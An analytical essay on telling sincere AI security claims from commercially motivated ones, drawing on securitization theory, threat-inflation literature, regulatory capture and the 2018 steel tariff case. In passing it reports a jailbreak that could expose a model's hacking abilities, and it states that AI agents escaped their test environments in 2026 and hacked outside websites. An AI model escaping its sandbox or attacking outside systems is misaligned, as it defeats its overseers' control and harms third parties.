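# Telling genuine security claims from commercial ones in AI policy disputes

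## Security claims, commercial stakes and why motive does not settle truth

A security claim is a statement that something threatens a nation, or people at large, so gravely as to justify special measures. Governments have made such claims for centuries about armies and foreign goods. In recent years companies and officials have made many about artificial intelligence. They have said, for example, that a model could help criminals break into computer networks or escape human control, and that a rival country will gain a military lead if it can buy enough advanced chips. Political scientists use the word securitization for the process by which an audience comes to accept such a claim and the exceptional measures that go with it.

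Nearly everyone who makes or disputes these claims has a commercial stake in them, meaning money, market position or funding that depends on whether other people believe the claim, so asking who profits does not separate genuine claims from commercial ones. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, which build some of the most capable AI models, said that such models were dangerous and needed regulation. Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press reporter Garance Burke, in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), that the companies seemed to want public favour and a hand in setting their own safety rules, at a time when both needed capital ahead of stock market listings. President Trump resisted the calls and lashed out at Anthropic, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, and dismissed talk of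 risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. He had a stake too, since AI has driven much of America's recent growth and his administration has struck deals with the firms concerned.

### The four parts of a security claim

Anyone who says "this is a threat, so we must do that" has committed to four separate propositions:

- existence: there is a danger;
- gravity: it is serious enough, and likely enough, to matter;
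- effect: the proposed measure would reduce it;
- necessity: nothing milder would do.

Each part of a security claim needs its own evidence, and one part can fail while the others hold up. *Is the AI existential threat real?*, a September 2026 collection of Brookings scholars' views, separates the question of whether the threat is real from the question of whether regulation can prevent it.

The main question in a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department was whether the department's response was necessary. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The government replied that national security did not let it accept restrictions, and the department declared the company a threat to the American supply chain. Even if the department was right that a supplier with a veto endangers the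 chain of command, it had an obvious milder remedy. Judge Rita Lin, quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, said the department "could just stop using Claude."

A commercial stake can bear on any one of the four without bearing on the others. For example, in June 2026 Amazon warned US officials about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, that could expose the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Fable. According to the unnamed sources behind Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Anthropic then had 90 minutes to take down Fable and a sister model, Mythos, and stringent export controls led it to take both offline. Amazon builds models that compete with Anthropic's but has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it could both gain and lose from a warning that hurt the company. Neither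 interest bears on existence, meaning whether the jailbreak worked, which a competent engineer could test.

A company can gain from stressing how grave the danger is or from playing it down, depending on the audience. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* described safety as central to Anthropic's brand, which gives the company a reason to keep the danger in view. Prospective shareholders may give it a reason to play the danger down. The filing Anthropic made before selling shares did tell investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who read the filing closely, found in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated problems of controlling the models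 as mostly routine, and played down the danger as a whole "quite a lot". The two readings are compatible, since companies list every conceivable risk in such filings, partly because omitting one invites a lawsuit.

The influence of a commercial stake is hardest to notice in claims about a rule's effect and necessity, because a company can be right about a danger and still pick, from the rules that might address it, the one that hurts its rivals most. For example, a ban on publishing models and a duty to test them before publication both address the same danger, but a lab that keeps its models private gains more from the ban.

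### Whether the speaker means it, and whether it is so

People in disputes over AI often confuse whether a speaker is sincere with whether the speaker's claim is true. Sincere and insincere speakers can each make true or false claims.

- Sincere and true: researchers warned in earnest that AI agents might get out of their test environments, and in 2026 agents from leading labs did, and hacked into outside websites.
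- Sincere and false: OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it that November, having seen no strong evidence of any.
- Insincere and true: a lobbyist who cares only about hobbling competitors tells a senator that users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published. They can.
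- Insincere and false, on a judge's provisional reading: in March 2026 Lin wrote that the record "strongly suggests" the reasons for labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk "were pretextual" and the real motive retaliation, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

People's sincerity can be judged from what they wrote privately, what they said before they had anything to gain, and what they stand to lose by their position, but the truth of their claims has to be judged from tests and incidents. Anthropic told investors that its safety stance could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). If so, warning is not simply profitable, which is some reason to think the company means what it says. It is no reason to think the company is right, because people often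 suffer for mistaken beliefs.

### The source fallacy

Rejecting a claim because of its source is a fallacy, as the AI dispute shows. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rebutted the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman sided with him, according to Nolan (2025) in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Sacks is himself a venture capitalist, as Lee (2025) noted in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, and venture capitalists make their money from the start-ups that strict rules would burden. If having a stake were enough to refute a claim, Anthropic's stake would refute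 "the danger is grave" and Sacks's would refute "the danger is not grave", but one of those statements must be true.

The source does matter when the hearer cannot inspect the evidence. Nobody needs a character reference for a jailbreak they can run themselves. But intelligence is classified, unreleased models sit on company servers, and outsiders often have nothing to go on except somebody's word. The useful question then is whether this speaker would have said the same thing had it been false. If the answer is yes, the statement carries no information, and the hearer should go back to whatever they believed before hearing it. They should not move to the opposite belief, which is the mistake people usually make with a speaker they have caught out. (How far to discount a speaker who falls between the extremes is a matter of arithmetic.)

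A speaker who controls the evidence can also mislead without saying anything false. The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, argued that the Bush administration made its case for invading Iraq by publicising favourable intelligence and suppressing the rest. An unnamed official told a reporter that the administration had not lied about Iraqi weapons and that "it was just a matter of emphasis." Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a related complaint about the September 2026 warnings. She told the Associated Press that talk of human extinction pushes aside dangers that already exist, such as the military systems that use AI to kill people. Her objection would stand even if all the warnings were true.

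Fight for the Future's *Statement* (2026), a press release from the campaign group, treats the industry's motives and the truth of its warnings as separate questions. The group's director, Evan Greer, said that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say" and immediately added that people should take them seriously about the danger of what they are building. These positions are consistent, though they sound contradictory, as long as belief in the danger rests on something besides the billionaires' word, and Greer did direct lawmakers to independent experts, researchers and affected communities. She accepted the industry's claims that the danger exists and is serious but rejected its advice on how to address it, asking for rules that would not entrench the largest companies.

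### Capture, and coalitions of believers and profiteers

Sacks alleged regulatory capture, a term with a stricter definition than its use in argument suggests. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry influence produced through identifiable channels. Lobbying for a rule that turns out to benefit the public is therefore not capture, and neither is a bad rule that industry did not influence.

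In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. In the classic theory of regulatory capture, which goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971, established firms welcome heavy regulation because it keeps newcomers out. Most of the experts worried instead that industry would secure weak rules or none. The use of regulation against competitors came up in only three interviews, and one of those experts thought this barrier hardly mattered when training a model already costs a billion dollars. Most of the experts interviewed did not think American AI policy was captured at that point. Wei and colleagues add that some corporate accusations of capture seem to serve the accuser's own interests, and that many firms that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

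This definition makes capture hard to use as a rebuttal. To show that a safety rule is the product of capture, a critic must show that it harms the public, which depends largely on whether the danger is real and the rule reduces it. Those are the points in dispute. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Don't let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026), accused Anthropic of seeking regulations to protect its incumbent position. Even if that is Anthropic's motive, the reader still has to decide whether the regulations are any good.

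Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why support for regulation comes from mixed motives. In 1976 Yandle, an economist, joined a government council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and that some feared he might succeed in getting rid of them. His example was the law that closes bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists lobby for it out of conviction, and bootleggers support it because it removes their legal competition for a day. Both gain, and regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. Yandle thought such arrangements did best where there was a broad public concern whose "solution" moved money from one group to another. He expected them to last because people who have fought hard for a rule do not give it up easily.

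This theory suggests looking closely at the form of a rule, though it does not show whether drink is harmful. Bootleggers want Sunday closing, but they have no use for a measure that reduces demand for alcohol. Yandle recounted in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that scholars have since applied the idea to subjects as different as antitrust and the North American trade agreement. A later regulatory economist concluded in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) that the pattern is universal, while the moral arguments that win vary with the administration in power.

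Both sides of AI policy disputes include people with sincere beliefs and people with commercial interests. Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, publicly called for a pause in AI development when he resigned in September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the companies treated his post as a chance to advertise their own caution. Supporters of open models include people who sincerely think open software makes the world freer, and investors who hold shares in firms that publish models. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that companies don't need to pay people to change their minds, because they can find and support people who already agree with them.

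### Threat inflation

Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, political scientists who edited a book on threat inflation, define it as an attempt by elites to create concern beyond what "a disinterested analysis would justify" (quoted in the Cato Institute's *High Anxiety*). Others define it more broadly. *Threat Inflation, Russian Military Weakness, and the Resulting Nuclear Paradox* (2022), for example, counts any "speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger". The broader definition has the advantage of leaving out motive. One of the four explanations for threat inflation that Thrall and Cramer's book compares is psychological, so people can inflate threats honestly. An appeal to fear also doesn't prove that a threat is inflated. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, uses climate change as one of her two cases of the tactic, and the climate is warming.

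The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants a less military foreign policy, explains exaggerated warnings in economic terms. Agencies and contractors have budgets that depend on threats, and officials who fear blame for a disaster find it safer to warn too much than too little. A companion piece, *Alarums and Excursions*, adds that an expansive policy benefits a few organised groups while its costs are spread thinly over everyone else, so the groups that gain dominate the debate.

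Kaufmann offered four marks by which to tell inflation from ordinary caution:

1. The claims go beyond what disinterested experts would credit as plausible.
2. The speaker takes the worst case on a whole range of questions that have little to do with one another.
3. The speaker holds welcome and unwelcome evidence to different standards.
4. The reasoning is circular. The Bush administration cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

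He found all four in the Iraq case. A reader can check most of them against the argument itself, without guessing at anybody's motives, and they work equally well on someone who assumes the *best* case on every unrelated question. They are weakest for AI where they rely on disinterested experts, because academics depend on industry for money and for the computing power that large models need. In 10 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, experts named academia as a channel of industry influence.

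### Who gains from what

Companies can profit from denying a danger as well as from asserting one. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that the leading developers, whatever they say publicly, are private companies with an incentive to beat competitors, and that a race distorts how much they are willing to spend on safety.

| Party | Danger it gains from asserting | Danger it gains from denying or playing down |
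|---|---|---|
| Closed-model labs | Published models are unsafe: fewer free rivals. Their own models are formidable: prestige and a say in the rules | Their own products are risky: faster releases, calmer shareholders |
| Open-weight developers | Dependence on a few closed or foreign suppliers: public support for open models | Published models help attackers: no limits on release |
| Chip makers | Losing an AI race: more data centres, more subsidy | Chips sold abroad strengthen a rival: larger export market |
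| Cloud firms | Strong models need secure hosting: business for large data centres | Foreign customers misuse rented computing power: more sales |
| Investors | Anything that burdens competitors of the firms they own | Anything that burdens the firms they own |
| Defence and intelligence agencies | Foreign AI capabilities: budgets, authority, cover against blame | Military use of AI is itself hazardous: a free hand |
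| Elected governments | Foreign threats: wider powers, credit for toughness | Risks that call for domestic regulation: growth and investment |
| Evaluators, who test models | Untested models are dangerous: contracts and standing | A particular lab's model is dangerous: continued access to that lab |
| Safety charities | Catastrophe is likely: donations and influence | A friendly lab or donor is part of the problem: access and funds |
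| Academics | The risk they study is urgent: grants and attention | A sponsor's product is harmful: industry money and computing power |

Wei and colleagues describe the stakes of developers, investors and academics at length. Those of chip makers, evaluators and charities follow from where each gets its money. Many people ignore their incentives, though, and people's stakes can change. Two of the experts mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry, who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision of the EU's AI Act that would have exempted it. His change of position invites doubts about his sincerity, but whether the exemption was a good idea depends on what models like Mistral's can do.

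## How an issue becomes a security matter, and who benefits

People with a commercial stake in a ban, a subsidy or an emergency power get it only once others accept that there is a threat. The Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, studied how people come to accept a threat and set out a theory in the 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. The theory builds on Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), which treats "security" as a speech act, meaning that saying the word is itself an action, like making a bet or naming a ship. An official who calls a development a security matter claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to stop it.

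Securitization, on this account, has five parts. The Bush administration's case for invading Iraq had all of them:

- The securitizing actor is whoever declares the threat, in this case the president and his senior officials.
- The threat is a danger that the actor calls existential, such as the weapons that Iraq supposedly had.
- The referent object is whatever the actor says must survive, here the American people.
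- The audience is the people whose acceptance the actor needs, chiefly Congress and the voters.
- Exceptional measures are steps that people would not tolerate in ordinary politics, here a preventive war.

The declaration by itself is only a "securitizing move". In *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures* (2016), Rita Floyd interprets the 1998 book to mean that an issue becomes a security issue once the audience accepts the move, and that the securitization is "successful" once exceptional measures follow. Success in this sense does not depend on averting a threat. The 2003 invasion of Iraq was a successful securitization, though Iraq turned out not to have weapons of mass destruction.

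Buzan and his colleagues were inconsistent about how exceptional the measures must be. In one passage they required the actor to break free of rules, and in another they required the actor only to argue that an existential threat exists. The difference matters because democracies usually respond to emergencies by passing new laws and seldom suspend existing ones. Floyd therefore counts three things as exceptional in a democracy: new laws that only the threat would justify, new emergency powers, and the use of existing security agencies on a kind of issue new to them. An export-control office that begins to police software would meet the third criterion without breaking any rules.

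The audience is harder to pin down. In *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, Matt McDonald complained that the theory focuses too narrowly on the speeches of dominant actors and the moment at which they speak. That leaves out what listeners already knew, which probably matters a good deal for AI. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, predicts that threat claims meet friction where people have professional experience of the thing in question and very little where they have none. A radiologist who works with AI every day can check an alarming story about medical software against the software, but almost nobody can do that with an unreleased model or a foreign weapons programme. Easy acceptance is not evidence against a claim, though, because people can lack experience of a real threat, as most did with pandemics in 2019.

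### What the Copenhagen School would not judge

Buzan and his colleagues declined to judge whether a declared threat was real. "We do not try to peek behind this," they wrote of the act of declaring a threat, in a passage quoted in Floyd's *Security and the Environment* (2010). They thought such judgments would reduce their approach to a theory of perceptions and misperceptions, and they wanted to keep the analyst's job separate from the politician's. In their view, the analyst studies who can turn an issue into a security matter, under what conditions and with what effects.

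This is a reasonable way to do research. A historian can explain how a witch-hunt spread without taking a view on whether witches exist. But it gives little help to an official who has to make a decision, because warnings about a real epidemic and an invented one can involve the same five parts. Wæver knew that rulers would exploit this. He wrote that something is "a security problem when the elites declare it to be so", and that nobody could easily stop them from using this power for their own ends.

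The School thought securitization usually does harm because it weakens democratic debate and feeds conflict. In most cases its members preferred to move issues back into ordinary politics, which they called desecuritization. This general preference does not help tell one claim from another. Floyd added that a loss of democratic procedure is a decisive objection only for someone who values democratic decision-making above everything else, including the relief of human misery.

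### Floyd's match test

Another reason Wæver did not ask what speakers were trying to achieve was that his method used public texts and, he said, could not uncover people's "hidden intentions or secret plans". Floyd (2010) replied in *A revised securitisation theory*, the second chapter of her book, that he had confused motives with intentions. A motive is whatever leads a person to choose an aim, and an intention is the aim itself. Nobody can know for sure why Al Gore took an interest in the environment and not in economics, but an observer can work out from his actions what he was trying to achieve by treating the environment as a security issue.

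To make intentions observable, Floyd changed the definition of securitization. She dropped the audience's acceptance as the deciding event. For her, a securitization exists when the relevant agent changes its behaviour and justifies the change by pointing to the declared threat. That gives the analyst two things to compare, the declaration and the practice, and the comparison goes like this:

1. Write down the threat and the referent object as the speaker described them.
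2. List what the speaker, or anyone acting on the speaker's instructions, then did in the name of that threat.
3. Ask whether those acts match the declaration, meaning that they would protect that referent object from that threat.
4. If they match, conclude that the speaker intended to protect it. If they do not, look for what the speaker gained.

Floyd calls the matching cases "referent object benefiting" and the others "agent benefiting". The gains she means need not be profits. A speaker might get a reason to exist, or keep a budget that would otherwise have shrunk.

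Floyd's main case is American environmental policy. The US National Security Strategy first mentioned environmental security in 1991, and under President Clinton the idea became a fixed part of how officials talked. Floyd argues that the administration did securitize the environment, but she found that its practice did not match the threat it had declared. The administration named the American people as the referent object, meaning those to be protected, but she concluded that the beneficiary was the administration itself.

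A danger can be real even when the verdict is agent-benefiting, as environmental damage was throughout. When George W. Bush's administrations stopped treating environmental issues as security matters, the issues nearly disappeared from the political agenda, and Floyd thought that was wrong too.

The test needs a record of conduct, so it works better on a policy that has run for some years than on a warning made last week. It also works better on a government that calls advanced chips a military danger in a rival's hands and then licenses their sale.

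### Two ways the match test misleads

Bad execution can look like insincerity. A government may sincerely declare a threat and still fail to address it because agencies run out of money, courts block orders, legislatures refuse funding, or officials pick remedies that do not work. Clinton faced a Republican Congress for six of his eight years, which may explain some of his administration's inaction on the environment. An analyst can partly correct for this by looking only at what was within the speaker's own power. If an agency head warns of a grave danger but never reassigns any staff to it, Congress is not the explanation. An analyst can also check whom the failures benefit. Honest incompetence should hurt the sponsor about as often as it helps, so it is a poor explanation when every shortfall leaves the sponsor better off.

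The other problem with Floyd's scheme, which sorts cases by who benefits, is that a measure can benefit both the public and the people who asked for it. A vaccine maker that correctly warns of an epidemic will protect the public and make a lot of money. States can also benefit themselves and others with the same measure. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the United States gave up its biological weapons programme to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, which lowered the risk for everybody.

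A benefit to the speaker is weak evidence against a security claim when the proposed measure fits the threat. Any part of the measure that benefits its sponsor but protects no one deserves attention. Suppose a law requires AI developers to test whether their models would help someone make a pathogen, and also charges a fee that only three companies can afford. The testing might be worthwhile regardless of who lobbied for it. The fee needs a separate justification, because the danger of pathogens doesn't explain why developers should have to pay it.

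### When securitization is justified

People who call a security claim self-serving should be able to describe one that is not. The criminologist Ian Loader says that scholars of securitization, like scholars of moral panics, tend to assume that an alarm is inflated without showing it, which he calls "critique by insinuation". Floyd tried to supply the missing standard in a later book, *The Morality of Security*. Her *Symposium introduction*, a summary written for a journal debate on the book, lists eleven criteria that she adapted from the just war tradition.

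| Stage | Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Just reason | An objective and sufficiently probable threat to the survival or essential character of a political or social order, an ecosystem, a species or individuals |
| Starting | Just referent | The thing under threat meets basic human needs, or contributes to them; human beings qualify in themselves |
| Starting | Right intention | The speaker sincerely means to protect the referent object they named |
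| Starting | Proportionality | The expected good exceeds the expected harm, and only the good of removing the threat counts |
| Starting | Chance of success | Securitization is likelier to remove the threat than less harmful alternatives |
| Conduct | Proportionality | Measures are appropriate and aim only at the threat |
| Conduct | Necessity | Measures look effective and do the least overall harm |
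| Conduct | Discrimination | Those who carry out the measures respect a limited set of human rights |
| Ending | Timing | A just securitization ends when the threat has gone, and an unjust one ends immediately |
| Ending | Action | Leaders ideally announce the end publicly, and drop the language and the measures at once |
| Ending | Long-term aim | Leaders take steps to keep the issue from flaring up again |

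An actor that meets the starting criteria is permitted to securitize but has no duty to. Floyd left out the just-war requirement of legitimate authority because bodies other than states can securitize, including, in principle, companies and campaign groups.

She relies mainly on two criteria, just referent and right intention, to exclude agent-benefiting cases. A firm's market share is not a basic human need, so it cannot be a just referent, meaning the thing emergency measures exist to protect. Right intention concerns sincerity, and the match test is the obvious way to check it.

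Several other criteria help identify commercial motives without examining anyone's intentions. Only removing the threat counts as a benefit at the start, so a government cannot justify an import ban on security grounds by adding up the domestic jobs and profits it would bring. The conduct rules exclude provisions that reach beyond the threat, such as a clause a lobbyist added to inconvenience a rival. The timing rule applies to protection that continues after the reason for it has gone, which matters because the firms that gain from a measure will usually want to keep it.

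### Who decides, and how quickly

Loader expected the requirement of an objective threat to remain a "bone of ongoing contention". Criminologists have argued for decades over whether crime is a kind of conduct or a label that people put on some harmful conduct, and he expected the same argument about threats. Floyd answers that people should judge threats by the evidence available at the time. This standard does not say who should apply it, and the party with the most to gain may be the only one able to see the evidence. Floyd accepts that the theory needs institutions to support it, and raises the possibility of turning the moral criteria into law for courts to enforce.

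Loader's sharper objection was that Floyd's criteria take time to apply. They call for people to gather evidence, weigh it, and compare the likely results of acting and not acting, but to securitize an issue is to insist that there is no time for the usual procedures. Those who declare the emergency may also deny that they are securitizing anything, and so reject the criteria altogether.

Floyd thought the charge of denial leaned too heavily on moral panics, because people who securitize an issue generally know what they are doing. She took the point about time more seriously, but countered that in Britain in 2020, two weeks passed between Boris Johnson telling people with symptoms to stay at home and the legal start of lockdown. She also argued that familiar norms speed up judgement. Governments that go to war feel obliged to justify themselves in just war terms, which gives their critics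 a standard to hold them to, and the ethics of security might come to work the same way.

Two weeks is a generous example, since Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down its models in June 2026. When officials have to act that fast, the criteria are more useful for preparing rules beforehand and reviewing the decision afterwards.

Fiona de Londras, a law professor, raised a different problem, that many security measures are not emergency measures. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council obliged every member state to change its criminal law on terrorist financing. The Council set up a committee to monitor compliance, and further committees, offices and budgets followed. Their mandates have time limits, but the UN always renews them. De Londras doubted that the word "exceptional" fits arrangements that governments designed to be permanent, and if it does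 not, Floyd's criteria do not apply to them. Floyd conceded the point. This gap complicates the question of who benefits, because permanent institutions have more to lose from the end of a threat than temporary task forces do.

Paul Roe, who studies international relations, similarly argued that security work can eliminate a threat, but can also manage it or change the conditions that produce it, often without violence. In his example of a wave of burglaries, the police can arrest the burglars, householders can fit alarms, or the town can open youth centres that give young people something better to do. Only the arrests resemble the measures Floyd's criteria address. Floyd replied that she had begun with the most harmful measures because they are the hardest to justify, and agreed that the milder ones also need an ethics.

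### How AI came to be a security matter

Roe's distinction between eliminating a danger and managing it appears in the American debate over AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 statements and documents from US government bodies, technical and scientific organisations and experts, and the press. They tagged the passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and recorded how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together.

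A speaker using a "threat logic" names an enemy and demands urgent, exceptional action. A speaker using a "risk logic" describes diffuse future harms and proposes to manage them with precautions and rules. Two government texts show the contrast. "Militarization" made up 10.67 per cent of the codes assigned to a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, and 1.60 per cent of those assigned to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The figures for "regulation" were 3.34 and 20.32 per cent. The commission's report referred to China 696 times.

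Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to each institution's purpose. They also suspect that the party in power mattered, since most of the threat-based documents came from Trump's first term, but they had too few texts to be sure. The corpus is small, and only CNN and the *New York Times* represent the press. Two of the texts contained no security language. The study's counts also cannot show whether a speaker was sincere.

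Scientists and technical experts mostly described AI as a danger to humanity as a whole, a framing the literature calls macrosecuritization. One exception was Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* cast the United States and the "free world" as the parties under threat and China as the rival. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that he founded an AI investment firm and used to work at OpenAI, and that his professional interests may influence his views.

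They prefer the risk logic because it suits international cooperation better. They also observe that many AI policies need no securitization. The 2023 order made developers of the largest models report on training and test results, and drug companies and aircraft makers have similar duties. A speaker who declares an emergency to obtain a reporting rule is asking for much less than the language implies, which could mean either that the request is modest or that the language is exaggerated.

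In China, the government itself is the securitizing actor. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, drew on official discourse to argue that the central government presents AI as a security matter in order to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about technological backwardness, the regime's concern for its own security, and rivalry with other great powers make this message more persuasive. The government gains domestic cooperation rather than revenue. Zeng warned that the same message could push policy in an inward-looking, nationalist direction and damage the industry it was meant to build up. If so, the match test would find a mismatch here, but a backfiring strategy could explain it without bad faith.

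Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official AI policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. They mapped which terms occur within 15 words of each other and scored each pair. A score of 0 means two terms appear together no more often than they would by chance, and a score of 1 means they never appear apart. The table gives the terms that scored highest with "safety".

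| Jurisdiction | Terms most closely tied to "safety" | What the texts treat AI as |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | health (0.517), security (0.319) | a product that needs certification |
| United States | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | a system whose performance engineers can improve |
| China | stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226) | infrastructure that the state must keep stable |

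Guo and Zhang conclude that the three use the same words for different objects of regulation. Some of the contrast must come from vocabulary, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The American texts also include Biden's executive order, which Trump rescinded in January 2025, and Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts record what governments say they will do, not what they enforce. Still, the finding matters for anyone who applies Floyd's test across borders, because an analyst who starts with the wrong referent object will find a mismatch that is not there. For example, China's rules on labelling AI-generated content look irrelevant to "AI safety" if safety means a model that does not break down, but they fit quite well if the declared danger is social disorder.

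### Companies that speak the language of security

In early 2025 the White House asked for comments on a plan for AI, and several large developers replied in terms of national security. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes the replies at length:

- OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It said that state-level AI laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government.
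- Google described a "global AI competition" and asked for federal law to override state laws on the most capable models.
- Anthropic supported strengthening American dominance. It asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment and to address the industry's energy needs, but it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.
- Amazon said that policies favouring "technological dynamism and open markets" best served national security.

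None of these requests is a securitization in Floyd's sense, because nobody had yet acted on them. But the same comparison can be made between the declared threat and the request. OpenAI and Google named a foreign rival as the threat and asked for relief from American state law. That relief would address the threat only if state laws slow the companies down and the time saved would produce a lasting lead. Abiri disputes both. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months, so a few months of extra speed would achieve little. Anthropic's request for government testing differs because it would subject the company's own models to scrutiny as well as those of its rivals.

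Abiri argues that politicians and firms invoke the race with China to escape oversight, and he chose quotations that support this argument. The replies also answered a question that already contained the security language. Trump had ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and Google's reply quoted the phrase. A company that wants something from an administration will describe it in the administration's terms, whatever its executives think about China.

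The argument predates the AI consultation. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony called American technology companies a "key asset for America" and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

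## Import protection argued on security grounds

The idea that a country's industries are part of its defences long predates technology companies. From 1651, England's Navigation Acts reserved much of its carrying trade for its own ships and crews. Adam Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) largely against this kind of protection, and he thought the Acts were bad for trade. He still defended them, and called the main one perhaps "the wisest of all the commercial regulations of England", because Britain's defence depended on its sailors and shipping. The navy took its wartime crews from merchant ships. Smith suspected that hostility to the Dutch lay behind some of the provisions, but he thought they were just as wise.

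Anyone can run a similar check on a modern claim that imports of some good endanger the country. It takes four pieces of information:

1. how much of the good the armed forces need, compared with what home producers make;
2. how much home producers could make if they used their idle plant;
3. which countries supply the rest, and how likely they are to stop;
4. what would run short if they did stop, and how long home producers would need to replace it.

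The American steel case of 2017–18 is a good one to practise on, because the government published most of the numbers.

### How Section 232 works

The steel tariffs rest on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. The idea behind it dates from 1954, when Congress barred the President from cutting a duty if the cut might threaten production needed for defence. A year later Congress let him raise barriers too, and in 1958 it let private firms petition for them. The procedure now runs as follows, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962* (2026), a briefing by Congress's in-house research office:

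1. The head of any department or agency, or any "interested party", may ask the Secretary of Commerce to investigate imports of a product. An interested party can be a company that competes with the imports. The Secretary can also open a case without a request.
2. Commerce notifies and consults the Secretary of Defense, and takes public comment if it thinks that appropriate. It considers what the military will need and whether domestic industry can supply it. It also considers the harm that foreign competition does to domestic industries, including lost jobs, skills and tax revenue.
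3. Within 270 days Commerce reports to the President on whether the quantity or circumstances of the imports "threaten to impair" national security, and recommends action or inaction.
4. If Commerce finds no threat, the matter ends. If it finds one, the President has 90 days to agree or disagree and to choose a response, which can be a tariff, a quota or a negotiation. He then has 15 days to put it into effect.

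Under Section 232, Congress can vote to disapprove the result only when it concerns oil. *Section 232 Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that there is no penalty for missing the deadlines.

The statute does not define national security, but it requires officials to recognise its "close relation" to the nation's economic welfare. Before 2001, investigators generally asked whether imports endangered military supply or left the country too reliant on foreign suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 Investigations* (2018). In 2001 Commerce widened the term to include industries "critical to the minimum operations of the economy and government", and it has used that definition since.

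### The steel numbers

Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross opened investigations into steel and aluminium in April 2017 and reported to President Trump the following January. The figures below come from *The Effect of Imports of Steel on the National Security* (2018) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs these cases. The military figure is the bureau's estimate of three per cent of American production, converted to tons.

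| Steel in the United States | Million metric tons a year |
|---|---|
| Military need | 2.5 |
| Imports, 2017 | 36.0 |
| Use by "critical" industries such as energy, transport and water, 2007 | 54 |
| Output of American mills, 2017 | 81.9 |
| Total demand, 2017 | 107.3 |
| Capacity of American mills, 2017 | 113.3 |

American mills made more than thirty times as much steel as the military used. Even on the wide definition of security, military and critical needs together came to about 57 million tons, or 70 per cent of output. If all imports had stopped, the mills could in principle have met all American demand by running at about 95 per cent of capacity. The bureau made the same calculation for 2011 to 2016 and got 92 per cent.

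Most of the imports came from friendly countries. In 2017 the European Union, Canada and Mexico supplied nearly half of them by value, while Russia and China together supplied about eight per cent. US law counts Canada as part of the US defence industrial base.

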